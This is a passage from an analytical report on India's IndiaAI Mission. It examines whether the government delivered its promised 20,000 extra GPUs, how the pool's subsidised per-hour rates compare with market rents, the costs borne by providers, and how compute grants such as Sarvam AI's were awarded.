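| By 28 April | Letters of intent are out for round four | Trade press | Selected bids, number of chips unknown |
| 29 June | 45,000 | Organiser | Probably approved offers |
| 11 July | Capacity will grow | Vaishnaw | None |
| 6 August | 15 approved providers | Prasada, to the lower house | Approved offers, no number of chips |
| 12 October | 10,000 more to come from the latest round | Unnamed official | Planned |

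None of these is a count of installed GPUs. The latest available count is about 17,300, which Outlook Business reported in June 2025.

### The 62,000 figure

Priyadarshini's article appeared on 6 March, but Singh made the remark at the Rising Bharat Summit, where Vaishnaw announced the 200,000-GPU target on 27 February. Singh probably spoke within a day or so of that announcement, less than two weeks after the promise. Angel One's report on Vaishnaw's speech at the summit still put the existing stock at just over 38,000. The higher number appeared again in March, in news that the ministry had "added" 24,000 GPUs.

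The government had not added the 20,000 GPUs by March 2026, at least by its own count. w.media's *India's DC capacity almost touched 1.5 GW in 2025* (2026) reported on 20 March that the ministry had told the upper house of Parliament about 38,231 GPUs from 14 providers. This figure, usually given as "more than 38,000", is exactly the total from the first three rounds, including Cyfuture's 48 extra chips. Three weeks after Singh spoke, the official total therefore included no GPUs from round four.

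The ministry used the vaguer wording again a few days later. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* gives the total as "more than 38 thousand", and TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* dates that text to 25 March. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* summarises another government statement from that spring, which reported separately that providers had offered more than 38,000 GPUs and that the government was still adding 20,000.

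If the extra 24,000 GPUs were neither installed nor approved, companies had most likely offered them in bids. Yotta had proposed 17,000 Nvidia B300 chips in round four, which would leave a plausible total of about 7,000 for the other eight shortlisted companies.

IndiaAI's later table of approved chips totals 45,081, and adding Yotta's 17,000 gives 62,081, which is closer to Singh's figure. Singh may have been counting the chips that later reached the approved list together with Yotta's B300s, which did not. The match could also be a coincidence, since Yotta's 17,000 is a round number and most of the chips added to the table came from Ishan Infotech, which was not on the round-four shortlist.

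Singh may have been counting private clusters and government supercomputers outside the pool, since he spoke of what "India" had. Although he also said that 62,000 GPUs "were adequate for training the initial models", he can't have meant that those models used all of them, because the compute portal had allocated only 21,986 GPUs to all its users by late 2025. Whichever chips he meant, his remark is not evidence that the government had met its promise early.

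### Who won in round four

The fourth round was already well advanced when Vaishnaw made his announcement. Late in 2025, Singh said that the tender was in progress and that at least five potential new providers had shown interest before bidding. Around the time of the February summit, he told Outlook Business in *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem* that the Mission had "recently completed the fourth round of empanelment" and that he expected at least 20,000 more GPUs "in the near future".

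The interview makes it fairly clear that the 20,000 GPUs were supposed to come from this round. The government would not have had to start a new tender, which explains how Vaishnaw could talk of placing orders within a week. But "completed" was premature, because the letters of intent did not go out until late April.

Nine companies reached the technical stage. Six were already providers: E2E, Tata Communications and Yotta from the first round, and Cyfuture, Netmagic and Sify from the second. Paradigmit Technology Services, RackBank Datacenters and UrsaCompute were new to the pool. RackBank had bid unsuccessfully in the third round, according to StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure*.

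Yotta's is the only bid with a published number of chips. Its 17,000 B300s would have made up 85% of the 20,000, so the minister's promise depended heavily on one company. Yotta also said it would use this capacity for clients around the world, so Indian users might not always have had access to all 17,000.

An earlier batch of GPUs was slow to arrive. Yotta had offered 8,192 of Nvidia's B200s in the second round, and the government announced them as part of the pool in May 2025. Late that year, Singh still expected "around 8,000" B200s to arrive in January 2026. These were almost certainly the same chips, which would put their arrival at least seven months after the announcement. The official count of 38,000 already included them, so if they started running in early 2026, the number of working GPUs rose by thousands, but none of them counted towards the promised 20,000.

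Telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* reported the letters of intent on 28 April. It also reported that the lowest bids for B200s had fallen and that executives at some of the qualified companies doubted such prices were sustainable. Bidders had already complained about rising costs and short contracts.

Whether companies agree to match the lowest bids affects the number of chips as well as the price. In the first round, refusals initially removed 22% of the GPUs. Round four could have lost a larger share if Yotta, with most of the known chips, had decided the price was too low. There is no public list of the companies that received letters, or breakdown of what each company finally agreed to supply.

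The number of approved providers is partial evidence of whether the GPUs were added. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported on 6 August that Prasada, the junior minister, had told the lower house there were 15 approved compute providers, up from 14 in March. If all three newcomers had joined and no provider had left, there would have been 17. The simplest explanation is that the Mission approved one newcomer, while the other two failed the evaluation, refused the price or had not yet signed. Alternatively, two may have joined while an existing provider left. No public source names the fifteenth company.

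In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gave the number of successful companies as 14, which seems to contradict the August answer. But it counted ten companies from the first round and four from the second, so the figure probably came from an older list.

### Where 45,000 came from

Organiser's "45K GPUs" most likely comes from IndiaAI's table, which lists 45,081. That is 6,850 more than the total the ministry gave Parliament in March.

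E2E's 2,048 extra H200s and Ishan's 4,498 extra TPUs explain all but about 300 of the added chips. About two-thirds of the increase is therefore TPUs, which are not strictly GPUs. Excluding them would be unfair, because Vaishnaw's 38,000 also included some TPUs. But if "20,000 GPUs" is taken to mean 20,000 new Nvidia chips, this increase includes only about 2,000 of them.

The table has no date. If Organiser took its number from the table, the extra chips were listed by 29 June, about two months after the letters of intent. Yet the table includes no B300s and none of the three newcomers. Either the Mission had still not approved most of round four, or it was slow to update the list. The first seems more likely, since somebody had updated the table to include E2E's and Ishan's chips, but the second can't be ruled out.

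E2E may already have owned the H200s it listed. It had around 3,900 GPUs in the financial year 2024-25, according to the investor website Multibagg AI, but only 1,256 were in the pool in June 2025. Chips that a company already runs for other customers would still count towards the promise, because they would be new to the pool.

E2E's newer chips were taking longer. In the spring of 2026 its managers acknowledged supply-chain delays and hoped to have 1,024 B200s running before mid-May and another 1,024 a couple of months later. But the company described its "current footprint" as about 5,050 GPUs. That is almost exactly the earlier 3,900 plus the first 1,024 B200s and 128 chips of another new model, so E2E appears to have counted the B200s before they were running, a practice it evidently shares with the government.

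Most writers kept using the old total of more than 38,000 GPUs. Business Standard (2026) described that total as "now available" in late June. On 23 July, Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) gave the same number for the compute portal and a target of 100,000 for the end of the year. Sahdev's *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) also gave the Mission's total as more than 38,000 on 4 August.

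None of these accounts contradicts the table, because 45,081 is also "more than 38,000", but a phrase that fits both figures is weak evidence about growth. *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that on 11 July, five weeks before his deadline, Vaishnaw assured industry leaders in Hyderabad that India would expand its computing capacity. The ministry's account called this "the need of the hour" but gave no number or date. The minister's silence is more telling, because industry leaders would have been an obvious audience for the news if the 20,000 GPUs had been arriving on schedule.

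### August to December

Prasada answered the lower house 11 days before the deadline. ANI's report of his answer covers approved projects, computing hours and providers, but does not give the total number of GPUs.

It does mention a purchase order for an AI computer of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, at a government data centre in Delhi. This is the only government purchase of AI hardware in the record for these months, and it is much too small to be the order that Vaishnaw had promised. At the ministry's rating for AIRAWAT, 1.1 exaflops would take about 1,760 A100s, and a machine with newer chips would need fewer. The government will also own this computer, unlike the chips in the pool.

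On 27 August, Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported that Yotta, which had offered most of the known round-four chips, would order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 of its GB300s. The total is nearly five times what the minister had promised, but these were Yotta's plans for its own business, and an order placed after the 17 August deadline could not have met it.

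On 12 October, Business Standard quoted an unnamed official as saying that the latest round of bidding would bring in 10,000 more GPUs, and that the government would buy five years of computing time from the winners. The article does not specify which round this was.

The tender with the long purchase commitment was probably a fifth round. The Mission had already selected its round-four bidders in April, based on prices they had set under the old terms. Changing those terms afterwards would have been unfair to companies that had bid higher or stayed away. The commitment also looks like a response to the round-four bidders' complaint about short contracts, which makes more sense if it came in the next tender.

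However, some evidence suggests that round four was still open. The article gives average prices "after the first three rounds" and doesn't mention any results from a fourth. If so, the government would have reopened the terms and perhaps lowered its goal from at least 20,000 chips to 10,000.

Either way, eight weeks after the minister's deadline, the government was still planning to add GPUs that it did not have. Even if it had approved all 10,000 that day, the total on IndiaAI's table would have risen only to about 55,000, about 3,000 short of the 58,000 that the Press Information Bureau had announced in February. A senior official told the same newspaper that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India, which gave providers little reason to hurry.

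No official statement from November or early December seems to give a new total. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026), published on 11 November, covers Nvidia's role in projects by companies such as Reliance, Yotta and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, but such private projects do not add to the pool by themselves. The web page with the ministry's "more than 38 thousand" text has a "last updated" date of 5 November 2026, but that date applies to the whole website, and the text has not changed since March.

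### The two deadlines

The government missed the first deadline, which was to place the order by 24 February 2026. The letters of intent, the nearest thing to an order, went out in late April, about two months late. An earlier step, such as finishing the evaluation of bids, would hardly count as "placing orders", because the winning bidders would not yet have been told they had won. Singh's remark about a "recently completed" round gives a little support to the view that Vaishnaw meant such a step.

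There is no evidence showing whether the eventual order was for 20,000 GPUs. The letters may have covered 20,000 or more, particularly if they included Yotta's full bid.

There is no evidence that the GPUs were deployed by the second deadline, which was 17 August or at the latest 24 August. This does not prove that they weren't, because the government has published no count of installed GPUs since the promise, and some providers could have connected new machines without announcing it.

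It is still very unlikely that 20,000 were running by then. Adding GPUs to the approved list is easier than expanding a data centre, yet the list had grown by only about 6,850 in the last version available. If round four kept the first round's six-month installation period, its winners had until late October, more than two months after the minister's date. Indian officials have usually been quick to publicise a higher total, even when it included chips that nobody had installed, so they would have had good reason to announce 58,000 if the pool had reached it.

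The other versions of the promise were not met either. Several headlines said the chips would join the pool within a week, but the ministry's total was unchanged a month later. The official release promised them "in the coming weeks". By late June, 19 weeks later, the highest total that can be traced to an official list was still about 13,000 short.

Some of the 20,000 GPUs may have arrived since August, as round-four providers that needed their full six months would have finished in October. As of early December, neither the ministry nor any of the nine shortlisted companies appears to have announced any such delivery.

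## What a GPU-hour costs and who pays

The usual advertised price for the national pool is about ₹65 per GPU-hour. Sahdev cited that figure in August 2026 and called it "a genuinely low price". Users of the newest chips pay well over twice as much, but even those rates are far below what providers can charge elsewhere, which gives providers a reason to add GPUs to the pool slowly.

### Where the ₹65 comes from

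In March 2025, MeitY told Parliament that the average L1 rate was ₹115 per GPU-hour and that the government would cover 40% of eligible users' costs. At that rate, users would pay ₹69 per GPU-hour. For them to pay ₹65 with the same subsidy, the average L1 rate would have to be about ₹108.

Later bidding may have brought the average down that far. In the second round, L1 rates fell by about 10% for six types of chip and by 20% for AMD's MI300X, according to PIB's price list. But Business Standard still gave the average as nearly ₹115 in October 2026, after three rounds. The newspaper may have reused the 2025 number, or adding expensive B200s to the pool may have offset the cuts.

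The ministry has not explained what the average includes, which matters more than the ₹4 difference. The first-round list in PIB's annexure has 15 rates for single chips. Their simple average is about ₹144 for hourly rental with no commitment ("on demand") and about ₹103 with a 12-month commitment. The official ₹115 lies between the two, so it probably mixes short and long rentals. Somebody who rents a GPU for an afternoon will probably pay more than ₹115 an hour.

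The ₹65 also assumes the maximum subsidy, and some users may get less.

### Rates by chip

IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide to choosing chips, lists on-demand prices from February and March 2026. The table shows these prices per chip and also includes the B200's later rate from round four.

| Chip | L1 rate (₹ per GPU-hour) | After a 40% subsidy (₹) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, before round four | 323.00 | 193.80 |
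| Nvidia B200, round four | 290.70 | 174.42 |
| AMD MI325X | 169.20 | 101.52 |
| AMD MI300X | 168.22 | 100.93 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153.00 | 91.80 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 153.00 | 91.80 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia A100 80GB | 135.90 | 81.54 |
| Nvidia L40S | 67.50 | 40.50 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.60 | 34.56 |
| Nvidia L4 | 44.86 | 26.92 |

(SXM is the version of a chip made for tightly linked servers.)

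Only the L40S, Gaudi 2 and L4 cost less than ₹65 an hour after the subsidy. IndiaAI suggests the L4 for jobs such as detecting signatures and running small language models. It suggests a machine with eight H100s for training a foundation model with 70 to 100 billion parameters, and each H100 costs ₹91.80 an hour after the subsidy.

A rate of ₹65 an hour is more realistic with a long commitment. In the first round, the 12-month rate for an H200 was ₹100, or ₹60 after the subsidy. In the second round, AMD's MI325X fell to ₹85.50 on a 12-month term, or ₹51.30 after the subsidy. Both chips are capable, but a startup has to be confident it will need them for a year.

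Yotta set the B200's rate of ₹323 in the second round, when it was the only company known to be offering that chip. The rate stayed the same through round three, then fell 10% to ₹290.70 in round four, as Telecomlive reported from the letter of intent. A team that rents eight B200s for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours. It would expect to pay about ₹374,000 at ₹65 an hour, but would pay about ₹1 million at the subsidised round-four rate.

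A B200 is faster than an H100 but now costs 1.9 times as much per hour, so it is cheaper for a given job only if it takes less than about 53% as long.

Neither Telecomlive nor the technology site Parameter gives a round-four rate for the B300, or a 12-month rate for any chip. The missing B300 rate matters because Yotta's 17,000 B300s made up most of the known capacity on offer.

Some of the official prices are strange. A user pays ₹1,020 an hour for four H200s and ₹1,125 for eight, so the second four add only ₹105. Eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory cost ₹3,175.66, nearly three times the price of eight with 80 gigabytes. A type that few companies bid for can keep a high price, as Locuz's H100 machine did in the first round.

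Older chips can also be poor value. The A100 is only ₹4.10 cheaper than the much newer H200. In February 2025, NxtGen's chief executive, AS Rajgopal, complained about the prices of A100s and L4s and told CIO Insider there would be "no takers" for them. NxtGen had made the lowest bid for the H200, so he had an interest in saying this, but the listed prices support his point about the A100.

### The same chips on the open market

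*AI Cloud pricing* gives the list prices of Nebius, a large international cloud company, after a recent increase. *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, from the Chinese business site TMTPost, dates the increase to 1 October 2026 and puts it at 17% to 21%, depending on the Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports "implied" rents for late November but does not name the index they come from.

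The table converts the Indian rates at ₹94 to the dollar, roughly the rate Parameter used for the new B200 price. If the rupee has weakened since, the Indian rates are lower in dollars than the table shows.

| Chip | L1 rate | After a 40% subsidy | Nebius, from October | EconoTimes, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.63 | $0.98 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $1.49 | $0.89 | $5.40 | $6.88 |
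| B200 | $3.09 | $1.86 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | Not known | Not known | $9.50 | $10.85 |

GPU-hours have no single market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised H100 price in mid-October at $3.53, well above what customers were paying. Akash Network, a marketplace for renting computing power, put the median B200 rent at $6.22 in August. Even against these lower figures, the L1 rate is about 40% below the market for an H100 and about 50% below it for a B200, before any subsidy.

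Most of the saving comes from the providers. Compared with Nebius, a subsidised B200 user saves $6.64 an hour. The government pays $1.24 of that, and the other $5.40 or so comes from the provider's lower price. The provider loses that $5.40 only if it could have found a customer at Nebius's price of $8.50, but the gap helps explain why companies might prefer to rent their chips to somebody else.

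The official discounts are less reliable than this comparison. MeitY's first-round list put the market price of an H100 SXM at ₹480, which made E2E's ₹170 a 65% discount. But it put the market price of a machine with eight of the same chips at ₹11,208.48, or about ₹1,400 per chip, and the discount at 88%. Locuz's machine, which has a different version of the H100, was listed with exactly the same ₹11,208.48 market price, so someone may have copied the figure from one entry to the other.

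The pool also saves users money on data transfer, which hourly chip prices leave out. Cloud companies often charge customers to move data out, and MeitY's list put the market price at ₹14.82 per gigabyte. The pool's L1 rate is zero, so moving out 10 terabytes of results is free instead of costing about ₹148,000. Storage is also cheap, at ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month or less.

The gap between the pool's rates and market prices grew during 2026, partly because L1 rates can fall but never rise. The pool's B200 rate fell by 10% in April. Between May and November, market spot rents for B200s rose by 28% and 12-month contract prices rose by 22%, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

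The trend may be reversing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before the end of November. But rents would have to fall a very long way to reach ₹290.70 for a B200.

### The bill for 20,000 GPUs

If all 20,000 of the promised GPUs were B200s at the round-four rate, and users kept them busy every hour of the year, the calculation would be:

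20,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 175.2 million GPU-hours

175.2 million × ₹290.70 = about ₹5,093 crore

With a 40% subsidy, the government would pay about ₹2,037 crore a year and users about ₹3,056 crore. One year of the government's share would be 45% of the Mission's five-year compute budget of ₹4,563 crore, and twice the whole Mission's 2026-27 budget.

It would be higher if developers of Indian foundation models used much of the time, because they can receive larger subsidies, sometimes in return for shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* describes one such stake. If the government paid the full bill for everyone, one year would cost more than the five-year compute budget.

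The government also has to subsidize the 38,000 older GPUs. At the average L1 rate of ₹115 an hour, a full year's use of them would cost it about ₹1,531 crore. Subsidizing all 58,000 GPUs would cost almost ₹3,570 crore a year, and the compute budget would last about 15 months.

Spending has been far below this because use has been much lower. By August 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. That is about 5% of what 20,000 GPUs could supply in a year, and subsidising that many hours on B200s would cost only ₹108 crore. The count probably leaves out some of the largest awards, since Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs alone would use 9.3 million hours in 95 days. Still, the Mission can afford to promise 58,000 GPUs mainly because it doesn't pay for idle hours.

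### The providers' costs

The providers do pay for idle hours, and their costs have been rising. Cyfuture AI, a brand of one of the pool's suppliers, estimates that duties, taxes, freight and insurance add 28-30% to the price of a $400,000 Nvidia B300 server, raising it from about ₹4.2 crore to ₹5.3-5.5 crore. Cyfuture rents out GPUs, so it benefits if buying them looks expensive, but Parameter gives a similar range of 25-30% for the extra cost of importing high-end GPUs. Businesses can usually reclaim GST, India's value-added tax, so their final cost is lower than Cyfuture's estimate.

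That server holds eight GPUs, which would earn about ₹2.04 crore a year if rented around the clock at the B200's L1 rate. The provider would need more than two and a half years to recover the ₹5.4 crore purchase price, not counting the cost of electricity, staff, the building and interest. At half that usage, it would need more than five years. At Nebius's B300 price, the same server, fully rented, would earn its purchase price in under 11 months.

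This estimate is rough because a B300 should rent for more than a B200. Nebius charges 12% more for it, and the same premium in India would cut the minimum from about 2.6 years to 2.4. Either way, the provider would still be paying for the hardware long after a one-year contract ended.

The longest term in the pool's published price lists is one year, although the government approves providers for three years. Commercial sellers can often get longer commitments. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures says in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that three-year commitments are better for securing capacity, but that startups struggle to predict their needs that far ahead. The pool's short terms therefore suit its users quite well but leave its providers unsure of demand in the second year.

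Providers also face currency risk because they pay for GPUs in dollars and collect L1 rates in rupees. If the rupee fell by 5% between order and delivery, Cyfuture's example server would cost about ₹21 lakh (₹2.1 million) more, and the provider could not raise its hourly price to compensate.

Memory has also become more expensive. Akash cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13-18% in the third quarter of 2026 and continue rising into the second half of 2027. Parameter reports that bidders in round four named memory costs and the weaker rupee as reasons to doubt the new B200 price.

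A small company can set the price for much larger ones. IndiaAI's table lists only 168 H100s from Cyfuture, about 1% of the pool's total, but Cyfuture's ₹153 bid caps the price of any SXM chips among Yotta's 8,192 H100s. Yotta had already agreed to cut its H100 price by about 15% to match E2E's ₹170, according to *Yotta to offer 15% discount on GPUs to match L1 offer* (Grover, 2025). That implies an original price of about ₹200, and Cyfuture's rate is nearly a quarter lower.

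A low bid can make sense for a firm with a few hundred chips, because the low bidder is first in line and can expect to keep them busy. A firm with thousands has to accept the same price and wait for whatever demand is left.

No public report names the company behind the 10% cut in round four. Cyfuture is an obvious candidate because it made 10% cuts in round two and was bidding again, but another bidder could easily have chosen the same figure. If the Mission asks Yotta to match the new rate on the 8,192 B200s it offered earlier, Yotta would lose up to ₹232 crore a year in revenue at full use.

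Nine companies still reached the technical stage of round four, so the terms evidently didn't put everyone off. But bidding is cheap compared with buying the GPUs, and a company can bid hoping that chip prices will fall or the government will improve the terms.

### Who pays for idle chips

In October 2026, officials told Business Standard about two changes that would improve the terms for providers. The government would buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest bidding round and encourage providers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates.

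The five-year purchase would shift the cost of idle chips from the providers to the government, because the government would pay for the time first and then pass it on to startups and researchers as they applied.

The latest round is supposed to add 10,000 GPUs, which could supply 438 million GPU-hours over five years. The official who described the plan gave two chips as examples, Intel's Gaudi 2 at ₹57 an hour and AMD's MI300X at ₹168. Buying all the hours would cost about ₹2,500 crore with Gaudi 2s or ₹7,360 crore with MI300Xs. With B200s at ₹290.70 an hour, it would cost about ₹12,730 crore, nearly three times the Mission's compute budget. A five-year commitment should bring a discount, but the government would need a large one, or more money, to buy this many hours on modern chips. The payments would also continue beyond the Mission's five years.

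Users would cover part of the cost through fees. If they still paid 60% of the price of each hour they used, the government would end up paying 40% of the total cost with every hour in use, 70% with half in use, and 100% with none in use. The officials didn't say whether users would pay the same share as before.

The purchase would also bring back the risk of obsolescence, since the government could still be paying in 2031 for time on chips from 2026. In return, it would be protected from rising rents. Providers would have a guaranteed income to show banks and investors, which is worth much more to a company deciding whether to order chips than a place on an approved list.

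Foreign sales would cost the government nothing. Providers would still bear the risk of idle chips, but they would have many more possible customers. The industry asked for this, and the ministry agreed so that providers could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. One official said companies could not offer the L1 rates to foreign customers, because the government subsidises those rates.

Indian users could lose access to GPUs if the plan works well. A provider that can earn $4.50 an hour from an H100 abroad has little reason to keep it available for someone paying ₹153 ($1.63) an hour through the portal. The officials mentioned no rule that would reserve capacity for Indian users or let them reclaim a chip when they needed it.

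Both changes rest on the officials' view that India has too few customers. But later that month, Business Standard quoted Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, as saying, "Right now, I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked." Suppliers had told Lalwani to expect a wait of three to six months. Other founders and investors described delays of three or four months.

These accounts can both be true, because the pool serves only part of the market. Many young startups have free credits from commercial cloud companies, so they have little need for a subsidy in their first year. Larger companies like Juspay can pay commercial prices but may not qualify for subsidised time, or may want machines under their own control. Some of the GPUs that officials count as available may not be installed yet. If so, providers wouldn't have to look abroad for customers who would pay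 more than the L1 rate, because some are already waiting in India.

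## How users get GPU time and how much they have used

Applicants for subsidized GPU time must prove they are eligible, then propose a project, and usually wait for a committee that decides once a month. By October 2026 the Mission had approved about 300 requests, and a few teams building foundation models held most of the subsidy.

### Applying for GPU time

Applicants register on the compute portal with a government digital identity, such as DigiLocker, and upload proof of eligibility. Established researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), at least 150 total citations, or a paper in a reasonably well-cited AI journal. A startup needs experience in AI, recognition from the government's industry department, and either annual revenue of ₹50 lakh or funding of ₹1 crore (about $106,000). The department recognises only companies no more than ten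 years old whose turnover has never exceeded ₹100 crore. Students, other small businesses and public bodies can also apply.

After an official checks the documents, the applicant submits a project proposal, along with any request for a subsidy. The proposal must describe the technical approach and expected impact and include a draft bill based on the portal's rates, so applicants need to know which chips they want and for how long.

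According to IndiaAI, the portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours, and the Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee (PMEC) decides on larger ones. But the Centre for Society and Policy, citing the Mission's end-user policy, says the fast route is only for applicants who don't want a subsidy and who request up to 5,000 GPU-hours on no more than 50 GPUs. Even then, students and junior researchers need an endorsement from their institution, and startups need clearance from a centre linked to the ministry.

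If that account is right, anyone who wants the advertised ₹65 rate has to go through the committee, however small the job. The fast route still offers the pool's unsubsidised rates, but 5,000 GPU-hours would run eight GPUs for only 26 days, or 50 GPUs for about four.

The committee considers how clear the project is, its importance to the country, its social benefit and the team's experience. It then decides how much computing to grant and what share of the bill the government will pay, up to 40%.

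Applicants can submit requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and IndiaAI publishes the approved list on the 10th of the next month. A startup that applies on 25 March should hear by 10 April, 16 days later. A startup that is ready on 26 March has to wait until 1 April to apply and until 10 May for an answer, 45 days in all. Registration takes additional time.

Successful applicants have 30 days to start using their GPUs before the approval expires. They pay their share directly to the provider, in its normal billing cycle. The portal's list of awards shows a separate duration for each project, so grants seem to have no standard length.

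### The reported seven-day limit

In June 2026, Abhijeet Kate, a consultant at digiCloud Solutions, told the journalist Akshita Singh that a "seven-day lease cap" on GPUs created "real operational risk" for fine-tuning (*India's AI compute race*, 2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, and a job that overran its lease could lose its GPUs before it finished.

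No official document seems to mention a one-week cap on GPU rentals, and the pool's prices make a general cap very unlikely. Providers in the first round bid monthly, six-monthly and annual rates as well as hourly ones (National e-Governance Division, 2025). They would have had no reason to bid the longer rates if nobody could rent a GPU for more than a week.

The grant to Sarvam AI is even clearer evidence. Its bill was ₹246.71 crore for 4,096 H100s, but seven days on that many GPUs would cost only ₹11.7 crore at the first-round rate of ₹170 per GPU-hour.

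Kate may have been describing one provider's terms, or a different scheme. He also said that vouchers covered 40-60% of users' costs, above the official limit of 40%. Or he may have been thinking of small awards, since 30 GPUs would use up 5,000 GPU-hours in just under a week. His broader complaint about short contracts and uncertain prices is more credible, because companies bidding to supply the pool have also complained about short contracts.

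### Sarvam AI's grant

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, was the first company the Mission selected to build an Indian foundation model. Its award is in the name of co-founder Pratyush Kumar. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a mid-2025 press report, puts the government's share of Sarvam's ₹246.71 crore GPU bill at ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. This subsidy was nearly 90% of the total the Mission had allocated at the time.

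Judging by the size of the bill, Sarvam's grant was probably for five or six months. At ₹170 an hour, the bill would cover 14.5 million GPU-hours, or 148 days on all 4,096 chips. At ₹140, the approximate H100 rate that Business Standard reported in October 2026, it would cover 17.6 million GPU-hours, or 179 days.

It is less clear who paid the other 60%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* and Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* both relayed a report by the news site Moneycontrol that the government would cover the full computing cost of training foundation models and 40% of the cost of other work. But Sarvam's award shows a subsidy of only 40%.

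The government's stake in Sarvam may explain the difference. In June 2026, *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times) reported that the government would receive 1-2% of the company in return for computing support. The government had invested no cash, and Sarvam had issued it compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares.

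Sarvam was then worth about $1.5 billion, so 1-2% would be $15-30 million. The table compares that with the possible amounts of support, at ₹94 to the dollar.

| Part of Sarvam's bill | ₹ crore | $ million | As a share of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% subsidy | 98.68 | 10.5 | 0.7% |
| The other 60% | 148.03 | 15.7 | 1.0% |
| The whole bill | 246.71 | 26.2 | 1.7% |

The subsidy alone would be too small for the reported stake, but either of the other amounts would fit. One plausible arrangement is that the government paid the entire bill, 40% as a grant and 60% in return for the debentures, which would make both the 40% on the list and the 100% in the press correct. This inference from the amounts could be wrong if the debentures convert at a discount or if Sarvam has received more GPU time since.

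The debentures were due to convert during Sarvam's 2026 funding round. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that the Indian IT company HCLTech led the first part of the round with $150 million of the $234 million raised. Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia joined a $75 million extension, which Sarvam had closed by early August. There seems to be no public confirmation that the government has received its shares.

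Sarvam has launched two models under the Mission, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller one takes up 60 gigabytes and would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while the larger one takes up 210 gigabytes and would need at least three. Serving many users at once would take more GPUs.

In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running other developers' models, including several from China. Critics questioned whether a company with government-subsidised GPUs should build a business on foreign models. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused its support, and the company said its commercial platform ran on GPUs bought with private investment. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the portal's list shows how many GPUs each user received but not what they ran on them.

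### Who else has received GPU time

By August 2026 the government had selected 20 foundation-model proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. According to NeGD, the early choices after Sarvam were Soket AI, with a planned 120-billion-parameter model for Indian languages; Gnani AI, with a 14-billion-parameter voice model; and Gan AI, with a 70-billion-parameter model for generating speech. Gnani has since launched a speech-to-speech model. Among the other teams, BharatGen has launched multilingual models and Avataar AI has launched a video generator.

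Foundation-model builders received ₹1,058 crore (83%) of the ₹1,275 crore in subsidies approved on the portal up to 8 October 2026, through 16 of the 304 approvals. These figures come from an analysis by ThePrint, which Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* Government departments and state-owned companies received another 12.5%, and researchers, students and fellows received ₹10 crore (0.8%). The remainder, less than 4%, presumably went mostly to startups and small businesses.

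The portal had 194 users in November 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. Half were researchers, academic institutions, students or fellows, 55 were startups and small businesses, and 42 were government bodies. The pool therefore reaches a fairly wide range of users, but most of them receive very little GPU time.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan note that some researchers received a subsidy of just ₹18. This is almost exactly 40% of the price of one hour on an L4, the cheapest chip in the price guide. These researchers seem more likely to have entered the hourly rate on the form where the total cost belonged than to have wanted a single hour, since few people would write a project proposal for one hour of computing.

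### How much GPU time the Mission has granted

The published figures on use come from different dates and measure different things. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports how many GPUs are "in use", while most other sources report how many have been allocated.

| Date | GPUs | Users or awards | Subsidy (₹ crore) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Not given | Not given | 111 | Press report |
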